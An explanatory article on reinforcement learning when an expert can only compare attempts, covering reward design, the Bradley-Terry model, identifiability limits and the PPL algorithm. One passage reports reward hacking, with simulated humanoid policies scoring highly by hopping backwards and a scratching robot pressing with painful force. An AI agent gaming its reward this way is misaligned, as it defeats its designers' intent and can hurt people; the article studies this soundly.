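# Reward learning when the expert can neither write a reward nor demonstrate the behaviour

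## Rewards, demonstrations and why both can be missing

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, usually called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The agent may steer a robot, set the dose of a drug or play a game. A person normally supplies the goal as either a reward function, which gives a number to each situation the agent can be in, or a demonstration, in which somebody who can do the task performs it.

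Sometimes a person can neither write a reward nor demonstrate the behaviour. The original example is the robot swarm, a large group of small and rather unreliable robots that must achieve something together. The person sets a goal for the group but has to program each robot individually, without knowing beforehand which individual behaviour will produce the group result. Researchers have since looked for weaker kinds of help that the person can still give, such as saying which of two attempts went better.

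### A robot looking for treasure

The lecture slides *Robotic modelling of the teacher's values and mistakes* (Sebag, Akrour and Schoenauer, 2013) introduce the basic ideas with a robot that has to find a treasure. At each moment the robot is in some state (its position and sensor readings) and takes an action, such as a step to the left. Its policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. A simple reward function for this task gives 1 on the treasure and 0 everywhere else.

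The agent's aim is the return, the total reward that a policy collects, with later rewards counting for less than early ones. For a policy π that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the return is

J(π) = E[ r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + … ]

where r is the reward function, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and E stands for the average over all the chance events along the way. With γ = 0.9, a robot that reaches the treasure after 10 steps and stops there has a return of about 0.35. If it takes 20 steps, the return is about 0.12. The shorter route wins although the reward function contains nothing about speed.

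At first the robot wanders without finding anything. Once it finds the treasure by chance, it can record how far away the treasure was from each state on the route. From then on it mostly heads for the states with the best estimates and occasionally tries something else, which corrects and extends those estimates. On a real machine, all this trial and error has drawbacks, which the slides list as "hazards and fatigue".

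Suppose a teacher drives the robot to the treasure a few times by remote control. The simplest way to use these demonstrations is imitation, also known as behavioural cloning. The learner uses every recorded pair of state and action as an example to fit a function that predicts the teacher's action from the state. Sebag and her colleagues name two weaknesses. The fitting methods assume that the examples are independent, but successive steps of one run are not. A single error may also ruin the run, because it can take the robot to a place the teacher never visited, where it has nothing to copy.

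Inverse reinforcement learning uses the same demonstrations to infer a reward function. The designer first chooses features of a state that might matter, which for a car could be its speed and whether it has left the road. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, and the algorithm has to find the weights. It starts with a guess, computes the best policy for the resulting reward, and compares that policy with the demonstration. It then changes the weights so that the demonstration scores higher than every policy it has produced so far, and repeats. The demonstration has to score higher by a margin, because otherwise the algorithm could settle on a reward that is the same everywhere, which makes every policy optimal. Once the weights settle, ordinary reinforcement learning uses the inferred reward to learn a policy. The method therefore needs a good demonstration and someone who knows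 which features to list.

### What each kind of help asks of a person

In *Programming by Feedback* (2014), Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues order the kinds of help a person can give an agent by the expertise they require. Writing a reward function requires the most, because the person has to assign a number to any state the agent may reach. Demonstrating a solution requires less, and improving an attempt the agent has made, as in a method that Jain, Joachims and Saxena published in 2013, requires less still. Ranking two of the agent's attempts requires the least.

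The same paper also orders these cases by how much the machine has to do, which increases as the person contributes less. An agent with a reward for every state only has to compute the best policy. An agent with a demonstration copies it or generalises from it. An agent that receives only rankings has to build its own model of what the person prefers and work out which attempts are worth showing.

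The order is not strict. Someone can mark the treasure's place on a map without knowing how to get there, so in that case writing down a reward takes less skill than demonstrating, though a robot might not be able to learn from such a reward in reasonable time. Ranking also takes effort. Akrour and colleagues acknowledge in their 2014 paper that the method in their earlier papers assumes dedicated people who take the time to watch the attempts and rank them reliably.

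### Four ways to lack a demonstration

Sebag and colleagues write that there are "no demonstrations in swarm robotics". Several different obstacles prevent demonstrations, and overcoming one does not overcome the others.

Even when an expert can perform a task easily, a robot may be unable to copy the demonstration because its body is different. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), point out that teacher and robot usually differ in their degrees of freedom, the independent ways in which a body can move, and may also perceive the world through different sensors. Some researchers use an "imitation metric" to allow for the difference between the two bodies. Using the robot's own attempts avoids the problem, since they contain only movements the robot can make.

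Remote control avoids the mismatch between the teacher's body and the robot's, but it does not help a teacher who lacks the skill. If a task calls for faster reactions or finer coordination than any person has, the teacher's demonstrations will fail even if she knows exactly what a good run looks like. The early literature rarely treats this case by itself. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag object more generally in *Interactive Robot Education* (2013) that learning from demonstrations requires "a strong expertise in the solution of the task at hand". This objection covers both people who do not know the solution and people who know it but cannot carry it out.

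An expert may be unable to demonstrate a behaviour that requires many agents to act together. Even a skilled operator with a perfect remote control can drive only one robot at a time, and the behaviour exists only when all the robots move together. One test in the 2011 paper involves only two robots, which run the same policy and have to explore an arena in step. Their sensors barely distinguish the other robot from an obstacle. An operator watching from above would see the difference immediately, so her demonstration would rely on information the robots never have.

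The last obstacle is that nobody knows which behaviour would achieve the goal. Akrour and colleagues (2011) write that the desired behaviour of the individual in a swarm is usually unknown, and compare the task to designing an ant so that the colony achieves a given end. Better equipment and more practice do not help, because the expert does not yet have a behaviour to demonstrate. A swarm is a good example because it combines this obstacle with the mismatch between the expert's body and the robots' bodies and the difficulty of controlling many robots at once.

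A slow, expensive or mediocre demonstration is a much milder problem than having none, because the learner still gets a record to start from. Akrour and colleagues remark that an expert's runs can hardly be considered optimal in general, and researchers in inverse reinforcement learning have developed methods to deal with this. Some search around a flawed run for better ones. Others choose the policy that does best under the least favourable weighting of the features instead of inferring the weights from the teacher, and the resulting behaviour is very cautious. A designer with neither a usable run nor a list of informative features cannot apply these methods.

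### Why a reward is hard to write

If nobody can demonstrate the behaviour, the obvious alternative is to describe it with a reward function. Akrour and colleagues noted in 2013 that a reward function should both reflect the behaviour the designer wants and give the algorithm a problem it can solve. These requirements conflict. The treasure reward meets the first perfectly, but it is sparse, meaning that almost every state scores zero. In a large enough maze, the robot may wander forever without receiving any reward to learn from. Designers therefore add smaller rewards for progress along the way, a practice called shaping, but they have to choose the size of each one and balance it against the others.

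In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues gave 30 participants from four American research universities an hour each to design a reward function and train an agent with it in a small grid world. Most participants were doctoral students who had used reinforcement learning or at least passed a course in it. Food lies in one corner of the grid and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at every step it has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

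Just over half the participants (53%) submitted a reward function that did not encode the task, meaning that its best policy did not keep the agent fed. One participant gave 1 to being fed and not thirsty, as the best state, and −1 to being hungry and thirsty, as the worst. They thought avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger, so they gave 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty and −0.35 to being fed but thirsty. Each judgment sounds sensible, but together they produce an agent that stays at the water and drinks indefinitely. It earns 0.3 a step there while it isn't thirsty, whereas if it walks to the food it risks becoming thirsty on the way and being penalised.

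Booth and colleagues trace many of the failures to participants grading states by how good they were in themselves, which 83% did. Only 30% mentioned that the agent adds up rewards over time. Almost all (97%) shaped their reward, although every available algorithm could have learned from the plain one (1 when fed, 0 when hungry).

A reward can also work for one learner and fail for another. In a separate computer experiment, the same team tried 5,196 reward functions on the grid world with different settings of a standard algorithm. When the rewards were ranked by the scores they led to, the ranking at a discount factor of 0.99 was almost unrelated to the ranking at 0.8. One reward function earned between 87,000 and 102,000 points over training at 0.8, but between 5,000 and 20,000 at 0.99. Twenty-two participants had tried several rewards and ended with one that worked at least in the easier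 layouts. Of these, 15 had discarded a reward that did markedly better than their final choice with at least one common algorithm.

This is a single toy problem, and some of the "experts" were advanced undergraduates, so the percentages will not carry over to professional work. The task was easier in one respect, though, because the participants had an exact formula for success and only had to turn it into a reward that an agent could learn from. Booth and colleagues say that in many settings, specifying the formula is already a challenge.

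Professionals do not seem to have a better procedure. In a survey by the same team, 92% of 24 practitioners said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found the same among researchers who train driving policies. It covers eight publications that describe how the reward was designed, and in all eight the researchers set up a weighted sum, then adjusted weights or terms until the car drove acceptably.

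Trial and error tests a reward only in the situations the designer tries. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from this limitation. A designer makes sure that the reward works in the training scenarios she has in mind, but the same reward can produce the wrong behaviour when the agent later meets a new kind of terrain. The paper proposes that the agent treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the scenarios she had in mind. The grid-world study supports the paper's premise. In that study, 83% of the submitted rewards worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% worked when they were in opposite corners.

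Some outcomes have no natural numerical value. In their 2014 paper, Akrour and colleagues give the example of a medical treatment policy, where the designer has to assign a reward to a patient's death. Any figure is fairly arbitrary, but it has to be in some proportion to the figures for side effects and tumour size, and the designer can only find out how it affects the resulting treatment by trying it.

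Another problem is reward hacking, in which the agent scores highly without doing what the designer wanted. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports a case from a standard benchmark for simulated humanoid robots, which has hand-written rewards for walking and crawling. Nine of 67 trained policies earned more than three quarters of the available reward, and human raters judged the movement of all nine unnatural. To check that the fault lay in the reward rather than the training, the researchers scripted two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both scored about as well as the trained ones. In another simulation, a robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch scored well while pressing on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons at one point, enough to cause severe pain. Only two people, both from the research team, rated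 the humanoid policies' movement, but hopping backwards is easy to tell from walking.

Language models now do much of this work, and usually do it better than people, as measured by the benchmarks' own scores. In Eureka, one of the systems that the 2026 paper compares, a model reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, writes several candidate rewards as short programs, trains a policy with each, keeps the best and revises it. In one round on a button-pressing task, the policy trained with the best of eight candidates succeeded in 89% of trials, and the policy trained with the worst never succeeded. This saves labour, but the loop needs a way to tell which policy is best. Eureka uses the benchmark's score, while other systems ask a person or a model that looks at images of the run.

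Even when somebody has already written a reward, people's preferences can be used to check it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a measure of how far a reward function agrees with a person's preferences between sets of trajectories, and warns that the measure is only as good as the preferences. A designer who uses it relies on the ability to tell a better run from a worse one, which remains when there is no reward to check.

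### The argument in four premises

In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) argued for learning from that ability alone. The title stands for active preference-learning based reinforcement learning, an algorithm that chooses which attempt to show the person next. Their argument has four premises.

1. The expert cannot write the reward. In a swarm she defines the target behaviour for the group, so the reward for the individual robot is unknown.
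2. The expert cannot demonstrate the behaviour, so inverse reinforcement learning has nothing to start from.
3. The expert can rank attempts. Shown a new run, she can say whether it improves on the best one so far.
4. Few enough rankings suffice. A person can give the necessary number of answers without unreasonable effort, and the agent ends up with a competent policy.

It follows that a person who has neither a reward nor a demonstration to offer can still train the agent.

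Akrour and colleagues qualify their premises, saying that the expert can "hardly" design a reward or demonstrate the behaviour and is "often" able to rank behaviours. They also use "expert" loosely, for someone who is "more a knowledgeable person" and can judge the behaviour without being able to produce it. The agent makes all the attempts, and each answer from the expert gives it one bit of information by indicating whether an attempt is better than the previous best.

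The number of answers matters because somebody has to watch every run. In 2011 the same three researchers considered a few dozen to a couple of hundred answers acceptable. The 2012 paper puts the requirement at a couple of dozen, based on two simulated problems: driving a car to the top of a mountain and choosing drug doses for a cancer patient over twelve months. In both, a program applying a fixed rule gave the answers instead of a person.

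## What a comparison between two behaviours tells the learner

A comparison is a person's answer when asked which of two attempts went better. The attempts can be whole trajectories or shorter pieces called segments. Either way, the learner has only the states and actions, and no reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) records the answer as a pair of numbers: (1, 0) if the person prefers the first segment, (0, 1) if they prefer the second, and (0.5, 0.5) if they have no preference. Newer algorithms such as *PrefO2O* (2026) also accept "no preference" as an answer.

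A numerical grade scores one run on its own. To grade consistently, a teacher needs a fixed scale, so that a 6 for the first run means the same as a 6 for the fiftieth. A comparison needs no scale, but it doesn't show how much better the preferred run was, or whether either run was good. For example, a teacher may prefer one robot's run because it searched more sensibly, even though neither robot found the treasure.

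A correction gives the learner more information than a comparison alone. The person changes the agent's attempt into a better one, so the learner knows which version is better and can see from the difference what to change.

People can also rank the actions available in a single state. *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2011) bases an algorithm on statements that action a is better than action b in state s, meaning that the agent does better by taking a and then following its current policy than by taking b and then doing the same. The program ranks the actions by simulation. It tries each action, follows the policy from there several times and compares the average results. An earlier method learned only from states in which one action clearly beat all the others. Cheng and colleagues' method also learns from comparisons between mediocre actions, so it gets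 more training examples from the same simulations.

A person who ranks actions has to foresee what each one will lead to. Nobody can do that for a swarm, but an observer can see which of two runs left the robots better spread out. The learner then has to work out which of the many actions in those runs made the difference.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn from comparisons, an algorithm needs an assumption about how the answers depend on the reward. Most algorithms use a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In this model, the probability that the person prefers run A to run B is

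P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(G(A) − G(B)))

where G(A) is the sum of the rewards in run A. The formula is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 when the two returns are equal. If A has a return of 2 and B a return of 1, the person prefers A with probability 0.73. If every reward doubles, the returns become 4 and 2 and the probability rises to 0.88. Most mistakes therefore occur between runs of similar quality.

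The learner starts with a reward model whose weights are arbitrary, uses the formula to compute the probability of each answer the person gave, and adjusts the weights to make those answers as probable as possible. The usual penalty for an answer is the negative logarithm of its probability. If the model gave the person's answer a probability of 0.73, the penalty is 0.31, and if the probability was 0.27, the penalty is 1.31. A single answer concerns the run as a whole, but over many answers the same steps appear in different combinations, so the learner can work out which steps raise a run's return. Ordinary reinforcement learning then trains a policy on the fitted reward model.

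Some versions of the model multiply the difference in return by a constant that represents the expert's reliability. Doubling this constant has the same effect on the probabilities as doubling every reward, so if the constant is unknown, the learner cannot tell a reliable expert with small rewards from an unreliable one with large rewards. This does no harm, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged.

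The model also assumes that people judge a segment by the reward collected in it, which Knox and colleagues dispute. The early preference-learning algorithms used a different model of the expert's errors.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

Other changes to the reward alter the best policy without altering any answer. Suppose an agent in a grid world loses 1 point for each step on dry ground and 2 points for each step through mud, until it reaches the exit and the run ends. The best policy is to reach the exit quickly by a mostly dry route. A three-step segment on dry ground has a return of −3, and one with a single muddy step has a return of −4, so the person prefers the dry segment with probability 0.73.

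If we add 3 points to every step, the returns become 6 and 5. The probability is still 0.73, because the extra points cancel whenever the two segments have equal length. But every step now earns at least 1 point, so the agent does best if it never reaches the exit. Knox and colleagues describe this reversal in a simpler grid world, where −1 per step becomes +1.

If every run has the same length, the extra points add the same amount to each run's return and the best policy stays the same. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) notes that shifting the returns of all trajectories by the same amount is undetectable but harmless. The extra points can change the best policy when some runs end earlier than others, as they do in most tasks with a goal. In experiments by Knox and colleagues, the standard model did extremely badly in grid worlds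 where run lengths varied unless they added a workaround, whether the answers came from people or from a program.

Researchers often avoid the problem by giving every run a fixed length. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) instead compensates for the problem by adding 50 segment pairs with artificial answers to each dataset. Comparing segments of different lengths would also help, since 3 extra points per step add 9 points to a three-step segment but 15 to a five-step one. A related remedy is to ask for some absolute judgments. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that, for a somewhat richer preference model, judgments against two fixed standards remove the ambiguity that comparisons leave.

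In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what would remain undetermined about the reward even with unlimited data. Some of the ambiguity comes from a kind of shaping in which each state has a height, and the agent gains points for climbing and loses them for descending. Over a whole run these points cancel, apart from an amount that depends on where the run began. Researchers have known since 1999 that such shaping never changes the best policy.

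| What the learner observes, in unlimited amounts | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| The exact return of every whole run | Shaping that cancels out over a run, and rewards for steps that no run reaches |
| Noisy comparisons of whole runs | The same, and a constant added to every run's return |
| Noisy comparisons of segments of any length | Only rewards for steps that cannot happen |
| Error-free comparisons of segments of any length | At least the scale, and in some environments everything except the sign and order of the rewards for single steps |
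| The best policy | Every change to the reward that keeps the same actions best |

The noise in these results follows the Bradley-Terry model. An expert who makes mistakes of this kind reveals more than one who makes none, because the learner can use her error rate to estimate how far apart two runs are in reward. Perfect answers would reveal only which run is better.

Knox and colleagues give an example in which this matters. An agent can play safe and get 0, or take a gamble that wins a prize half the time and loses 10 points otherwise. Gambling is worth 0.5 points on average if the prize is 11 points, so the agent should gamble, but −0.5 if the prize is 9, so it should play safe. In both cases an error-free expert ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing, so her answers cannot reveal which policy is best. Under the Bradley-Terry model, she would wrongly rank playing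 safe above winning about once in 60,000 answers if the prize is 11, and about once in 8,100 if it is 9. With unlimited data, these error rates would reveal the better policy, but no real expert will answer the question often enough. It would be quicker to ask her whether she would rather gamble or play safe. Skalse and colleagues show that such choices between gambles on whole runs determine the reward except for its scale, an added constant and other harmless changes.

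The table also shows that good demonstrations leave much of the reward undetermined. Suppose an action on icy ground leads to the goal half the time and into a ditch otherwise. If the expert demonstrates this action, the robot can infer that it is worth taking on average, but not which of the two outcomes she likes. If the robot later moves to ground where the action always ends in the ditch, the inferred reward may be quite wrong. Skalse and colleagues prove that rewards inferred from demonstrations can have essentially any value wherever the new environment behaves differently from the old one. Comparing a run that reached the goal with one that ended in the ditch would have shown which outcome the expert prefers.

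These results describe a best case, in which the expert answers every possible question many times and errs exactly as the model predicts. But a real person who sees the same pair twice will probably repeat her first answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that in practice comparisons determine differences in reward only for the kinds of behaviour that people were asked about.

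Knox and colleagues propose a different model, in which people compare the regret of two segments, meaning the return each gives up compared with the best possible decisions. With a prize of 11, a person who judges this way prefers the gamble even when it loses, and with a prize of 9 she prefers playing safe even to a gamble that wins. Her answers reveal the best policy even if she makes no errors. Adding a constant to the reward at every step also changes which decisions are best, and so changes her answers. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited answers of this kind are always enough to learn a reward with the correct optimal policies. However, the person has to recognise good decisions, and they acknowledge that this is less likely where she has less expertise, which is a serious limitation for an expert who doesn't know how the task should be done.

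### Preferences that no reward reproduces

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that the expert's answers come from some reward function. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that no Markov reward can express certain tasks. Markov rewards, the usual kind in reinforcement learning, depend only on the current step and not on what happened earlier. The result holds whether the task is a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies from better to worse, or an ordering of trajectories, which is what comparisons supply.

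Their counterexample needs only two states and two actions. Imagine a robot that patrols a building and passes two junctions, turning left or right at each. Its owner wants it to look at both sides of the building, so turning left and then right is good, and so is turning right and then left. Turning the same way twice is bad. Let a and b be the rewards for turning left and right at the first junction, and c and d the rewards for turning left and right at the second. The four routes then earn

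- left, right: a + d
- right, left: b + c
- left, left: a + c
- right, right: b + d

The two good routes together earn a + b + c + d, the same total as the two bad ones, so the good routes can't both earn more than both bad ones. Discounting doesn't change this, since it only multiplies c and d by the same factor. Even if the owner answers every question about these routes correctly, the learner will not find a reward for single steps that agrees with her answers.

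*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives five conditions that preferences must meet for a Markov reward to exist. Four are the classical conditions for rational choice under uncertainty, such as that the person can compare any two prospects and that her preferences are not circular. The fifth concerns time, and implies that adding the same step before two continuations never reverses the preference between them. The patrol task violates this condition because a right turn is better after a left turn and worse after a right turn.

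A doctor who would not accept any increase in the risk of death, however small, for any gain in comfort violates continuity, the classical condition that a good enough prize makes some small risk worth taking. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, show when such preferences need a reward with two numbers, the second used only to break ties in the first. Cheng and colleagues drop the requirement that all runs be comparable. If a treatment has to do well on several criteria at once, they let the learner rank one course of treatment above another only if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one.

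Abel and colleagues measured how common the problem is by drawing random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, most with four states and three actions, and testing 200 sets for each setting. In nearly all settings, some sets had no matching reward, and failures became more frequent as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Random sets of policies are a poor guide to what people want, so these rates do not show how often practical tasks would fail in this way. A single policy is much easier to reward. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives a reward of 1 when the agent takes the action the policy prescribes and −1 otherwise, but the designer must already know the right behaviour to write this reward.

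The limitation applies to rewards for single steps, not to comparisons. If the robot remembers its first turn, the reward at the second junction can depend on it. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) confirms that a reward machine, which is a reward function with a small memory, can express an ordering like that of the patrol task. A model that scores each run as a whole can too, by giving 1 to the good routes and 0 to the bad ones. The early preference-learning algorithms scored whole runs, so the counterexample does not affect them. However, with such a score the agent gets no feedback until the run ends.

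### How much a few answers can settle

Even if a suitable reward exists, the expert may not give enough answers to find it. An answer with two possible values carries at most one bit of information, so n answers can distinguish at most 2ⁿ possibilities. Allowing "no preference" as a third answer raises the limit only to about 1.6 bits per answer.

An agent that can move in four directions on a grid of 100 cells has 4¹⁰⁰, or 2²⁰⁰, possible policies. If the learner knows nothing else, an expert who wants one particular policy has to give at least 200 answers. With the roughly two dozen answers that Akrour and colleagues reported in 2012, a learner can distinguish at most about 17 million possibilities. The rest of the information has to come from elsewhere, such as the designer's choice of features or the agent's own practice in a simulator. If the learner already knows that the reward is a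 weighted sum of ten features, and needs each weight only to one of 100 levels, the minimum falls to 67 answers. It is lower still in many tasks, because many different policies are good enough.

The learner needs more answers if the expert makes mistakes. An answer that is right with probability 0.88 carries 0.47 bits, but one that is right with probability 0.73 carries only 0.16, so the learner needs about 1,250 answers instead of 200. The learner also gains almost nothing from a question whose answer it can already predict, or from one that compares two nearly equal runs, because the expert's answer is then close to a coin toss. The most useful question is one where the learner is unsure but the expert is not. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, choose whole batches of questions with methods from the statistical design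 of experiments, and prove that the agent's policy improves as the answers accumulate.

Counting bits gives a minimum number of answers, but it does not show that any practical algorithm can manage with so few. Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Sign-SZPO*, prove that a certain number is enough for an algorithm that works without a reward model. The policy depends on d adjustable numbers, such as the weights of a neural network. In each round the algorithm goes through these steps:

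1. It shifts all d numbers slightly in a random direction.
2. It makes a batch of runs with the old policy and another with the shifted one, and asks the expert which batch was better on average.
3. It repeats the question with fresh batches and takes a majority vote.
4. It moves the policy a little in the random direction if the shifted policy won, and in the opposite direction if it lost.

Zhang and Ying's guarantee concerns how steeply the policy's average return would still rise if the algorithm changed the d numbers in the best direction. Call this slope ε. Their convergence rate implies that, leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors, the number of answers needed to bring the slope down to ε grows in proportion to

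H d³ / (s² ε⁶)

where H is the number of steps in a run and s measures how sharply the expert distinguishes batches of nearly equal quality. Doubling the number of weights requires eight times as many answers, and halving the slope requires 64 times as many. If the expert is twice as discerning, a quarter of the answers will do. This is an upper limit that covers the worst case, so an easy task may take far fewer.

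The proof assumes that the expert's chance of preferring a batch rises smoothly with how far its average return exceeds the other's, and is one half when the two returns are equal. It also assumes that the policy's average return changes smoothly with the d numbers. It does not require the logistic curve of the Bradley-Terry model or a reward for each step. Under these assumptions, the algorithm approaches a policy that no small change would noticeably improve, but a very different policy might still be much better.

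The expert has to judge larger batches to reach a smaller slope, because chance has too much influence on a few runs. Zhang and Ying concede that people may not be good at averaging over a large batch, and a program gave the answers in their experiments.

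## Learning from comparisons of the machine's own attempts

In 2011 Akrour and colleagues published Preference-based Policy Learning (PPL), the first of their algorithms for an expert who can compare attempts but can offer neither a reward nor a demonstration. The expert begins by ranking two attempts. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. The robot makes an attempt with a new policy while the expert watches.
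2. The expert ranks this attempt against the earlier ones.
3. A program on the robot fits a reward model to all the rankings so far.
4. The robot tries out further policies without the expert, scores them with the reward model, and selects one to show next.

The fourth step saves the expert's time. In PPL's maze experiment, the robot tried about 70 policies by itself for each one it showed.

Akrour and colleagues designed PPL to work without a simulator. The computation needed to simulate a swarm grows faster than the number of robots, and cheap robots of the same type differ enough to make a simulation inaccurate. Without a simulator, the reward model has to rely on what the robot itself senses and does. It cannot use facts that only an outside observer would know, such as the robot's distance from its target.

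Random policies mostly produce dull behaviour that is hard to rank, so PPL selects the first two attempts from a batch of random ones. It picks the attempt with the most varied sensor readings, then the attempt that differs most from it. In the experiments, this selection made little difference after the first few steps.

### Describing behaviour by sensor readings

The policies in PPL's robot experiments are small neural networks, which use adjustable weights to turn sensor readings into motor commands. The maze robot has eight infrared sensors and two motors, and its network has 121 weights. A reward model could take these weights as input and learn which networks are good. Akrour and colleagues tested a version of PPL that did this, but it learned very little and needed as many answers as a search with no reward model.

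The expert judges the robot's behaviour, which a tiny change in the network can alter completely. For example, the robot might turn right instead of left at the first obstacle and end up in a different part of the maze. The expert may then rank the two runs far apart, although the networks are almost identical.

PPL therefore scores a description of the behaviour built from the robot's log. At each time step, the log contains all the sensor readings and motor commands, ten numbers in total for the maze robot. The program keeps a collection of typical entries and adds a new one if it differs from each of them by more than a threshold ε in at least one number. Each entry in the collection represents a sensorimotor state, such as driving forward with a wall close on the left. The program then describes a run by a histogram of the share of time the robot spent in each state.

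Nobody has to decide beforehand which features matter. The collection of states can grow during training without invalidating earlier histograms, because the program enters a zero in them for any state discovered later. With ε set to 0.45, the robot experiments produced fewer than 1,000 states.

The number of states rises very steeply as ε gets smaller, which Akrour and colleagues consider the main limitation of the method. A histogram also ignores the order of events, so a robot that reaches the target and then leaves it can have the same histogram as one that arrives at the end. Places that look alike to the sensors count as one state, so in an empty arena there would be only one state and the program could not tell policies apart.

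### Turning rankings into a score

The reward model gives each state a weight. To score an attempt, it multiplies the share of time in each state by that state's weight and adds up the results. For an attempt with histogram u and weights w, the score is

J(u) = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + w₃u₃ + …

The algorithm that finds the weights is a ranking support vector machine. It minimises

½ (w₁² + w₂² + w₃² + …) + C × (sum of all shortfalls)

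The better attempt in each ranked pair should score at least 1 more than the worse one. If the difference is only 0.6, the shortfall is 0.4. C is the penalty for each unit of shortfall. The first term keeps the weights small. Without it, the algorithm could achieve any difference in score by scaling up all the weights. Unlike the Bradley-Terry model, this method does not assign a probability to each answer.

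Suppose a robot has three sensorimotor states: facing a wall, crossing open floor and standing near a lamp. In its first attempt it spends 70% of the time facing a wall and 30% on open floor, which gives the histogram (0.7, 0.3, 0). The expert prefers the second attempt, which has the histogram (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The penalty C is 100.

Subtracting the first histogram from the second gives (−0.5, 0, 0.5), so the second attempt scores at least 1 more if

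−0.5 w₁ + 0.5 w₃ ≥ 1

The robot spent equally long on open floor in both attempts, so w₂ has no effect on the difference and its smallest value is 0. The other two weights contribute equally, and the smallest values that meet the condition are w₁ = −1 and w₃ = 1. With weights (−1, 0, 1), the first attempt scores −0.7 and the second 0.3, exactly 1 apart.

With these weights, the minimised quantity is 1. Halving them would reduce the first term to 0.25 but create a shortfall of 0.5, which adds 50 when C is 100. If C were 1, the shortfall would add only 0.5, and the halved weights would be the better solution. Both sets of weights rank all attempts in the same order.

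After one answer, the robot already looks for policies that keep it away from walls and near the lamp. Later answers may change what it looks for. A state can receive a high weight early in training because only the better attempts reach it, then lose that weight once every attempt reaches it.

### Searching for something better

A state that the robot has never visited has a weight of zero, so the reward model gives no credit for discovering it. PPL adds a bonus for attempts that visit different states from all the earlier ones. If a states occur only in the first of two attempts, b only in the second and c in both, their difference is

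(a + b − c) / √((a + c)(b + c))

This equals −1 when both attempts visit exactly the same states. The bonus depends on the most similar earlier attempt. PPL increases its influence after an attempt that beats the earlier ones and reduces it after a failure.

To find a new policy, PPL makes seven copies of the best network and randomly changes the weights of each. The robot runs all seven, and PPL keeps the one with the highest sum of score and bonus. In the maze experiment, PPL repeats this ten times before it shows the expert anything.

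Akrour and colleagues prove that PPL makes progress on an artificial problem called RiverSwim. The agent starts at the left end of a row of N states and has to reach the right end. Its policy specifies "left" or "right" for each state, so the agent moves right until it reaches a state marked "left". The expert prefers whichever attempt gets further. PPL copies the best policy and flips each entry with probability 1/N.

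To get exactly one state further, the copy has to flip the entry that stopped the agent and leave all earlier ones alone. The probability of this is at least

(1/N) × (1 − 1/N)^(N−1) > 1/(eN)

where e is about 2.718. With 20 states, the probability is at least 1.8% per copy, so the search needs at most 54 copies on average to produce an improvement. Akrour and colleagues also show that PPL will then select the improved policy, as long as the bonus has little enough influence. The proof assumes an expert who never makes a mistake and a task in which every step forward is visible progress. They offer no such guarantee for the robot tasks.

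### The maze and the two robots

For reproducibility, Akrour and colleagues ran PPL's experiments in a publicly available robot simulator, although they designed the method to work without one. A program, rather than a person, compared the attempts. They averaged the results over 41 runs.

In the first robot task, the robot had 2,000 time steps to cross a maze, which takes an ideal controller about 1,000. Its infrared sensors reach only 6 centimetres, so all places far from a wall look the same to it. The simulated expert preferred the attempt that reached the goal earlier or, if neither attempt reached it, the one that came closer. It declared a tie if the difference was less than 50 time steps or 50 units of distance.

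PPL reached the goal after showing the expert 39 attempts on average. A similar search that asked the expert directly, without a reward model, needed 140. The reward model helped by filtering out policies not worth showing to the expert. A search that only looked for new behaviour did worse than either, although on a simple four-by-four grid it found a solution after about 20 attempts, compared with 30 for PPL.

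The saving in the maze requires many more runs by the robot. It makes 70 runs that the expert doesn't see for each attempt it shows, and needs roughly 2,700 runs to reach the goal, while the search without a reward model needs about 140. The additional runs matter little in a simulator, but on a real robot they would take a long time and wear out the machine.

PPL saved more answers in the second task, in which two robots explored an arena together. This task is the closest any of these experiments comes to a swarm. The simulated expert counted the floor tiles that either robot explored while the two were close together, but under most policies the robots wandered apart. PPL needed about a tenth as many answers as the search without a reward model.

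### Choosing the most useful attempt

The bonus in PPL is a rule of thumb that favours anything different. Its successor, APRIL (Akrour et al., 2012), instead estimates how much the robot would gain from showing an attempt. The expert also has less to do, because she compares each new attempt only with the best one so far.

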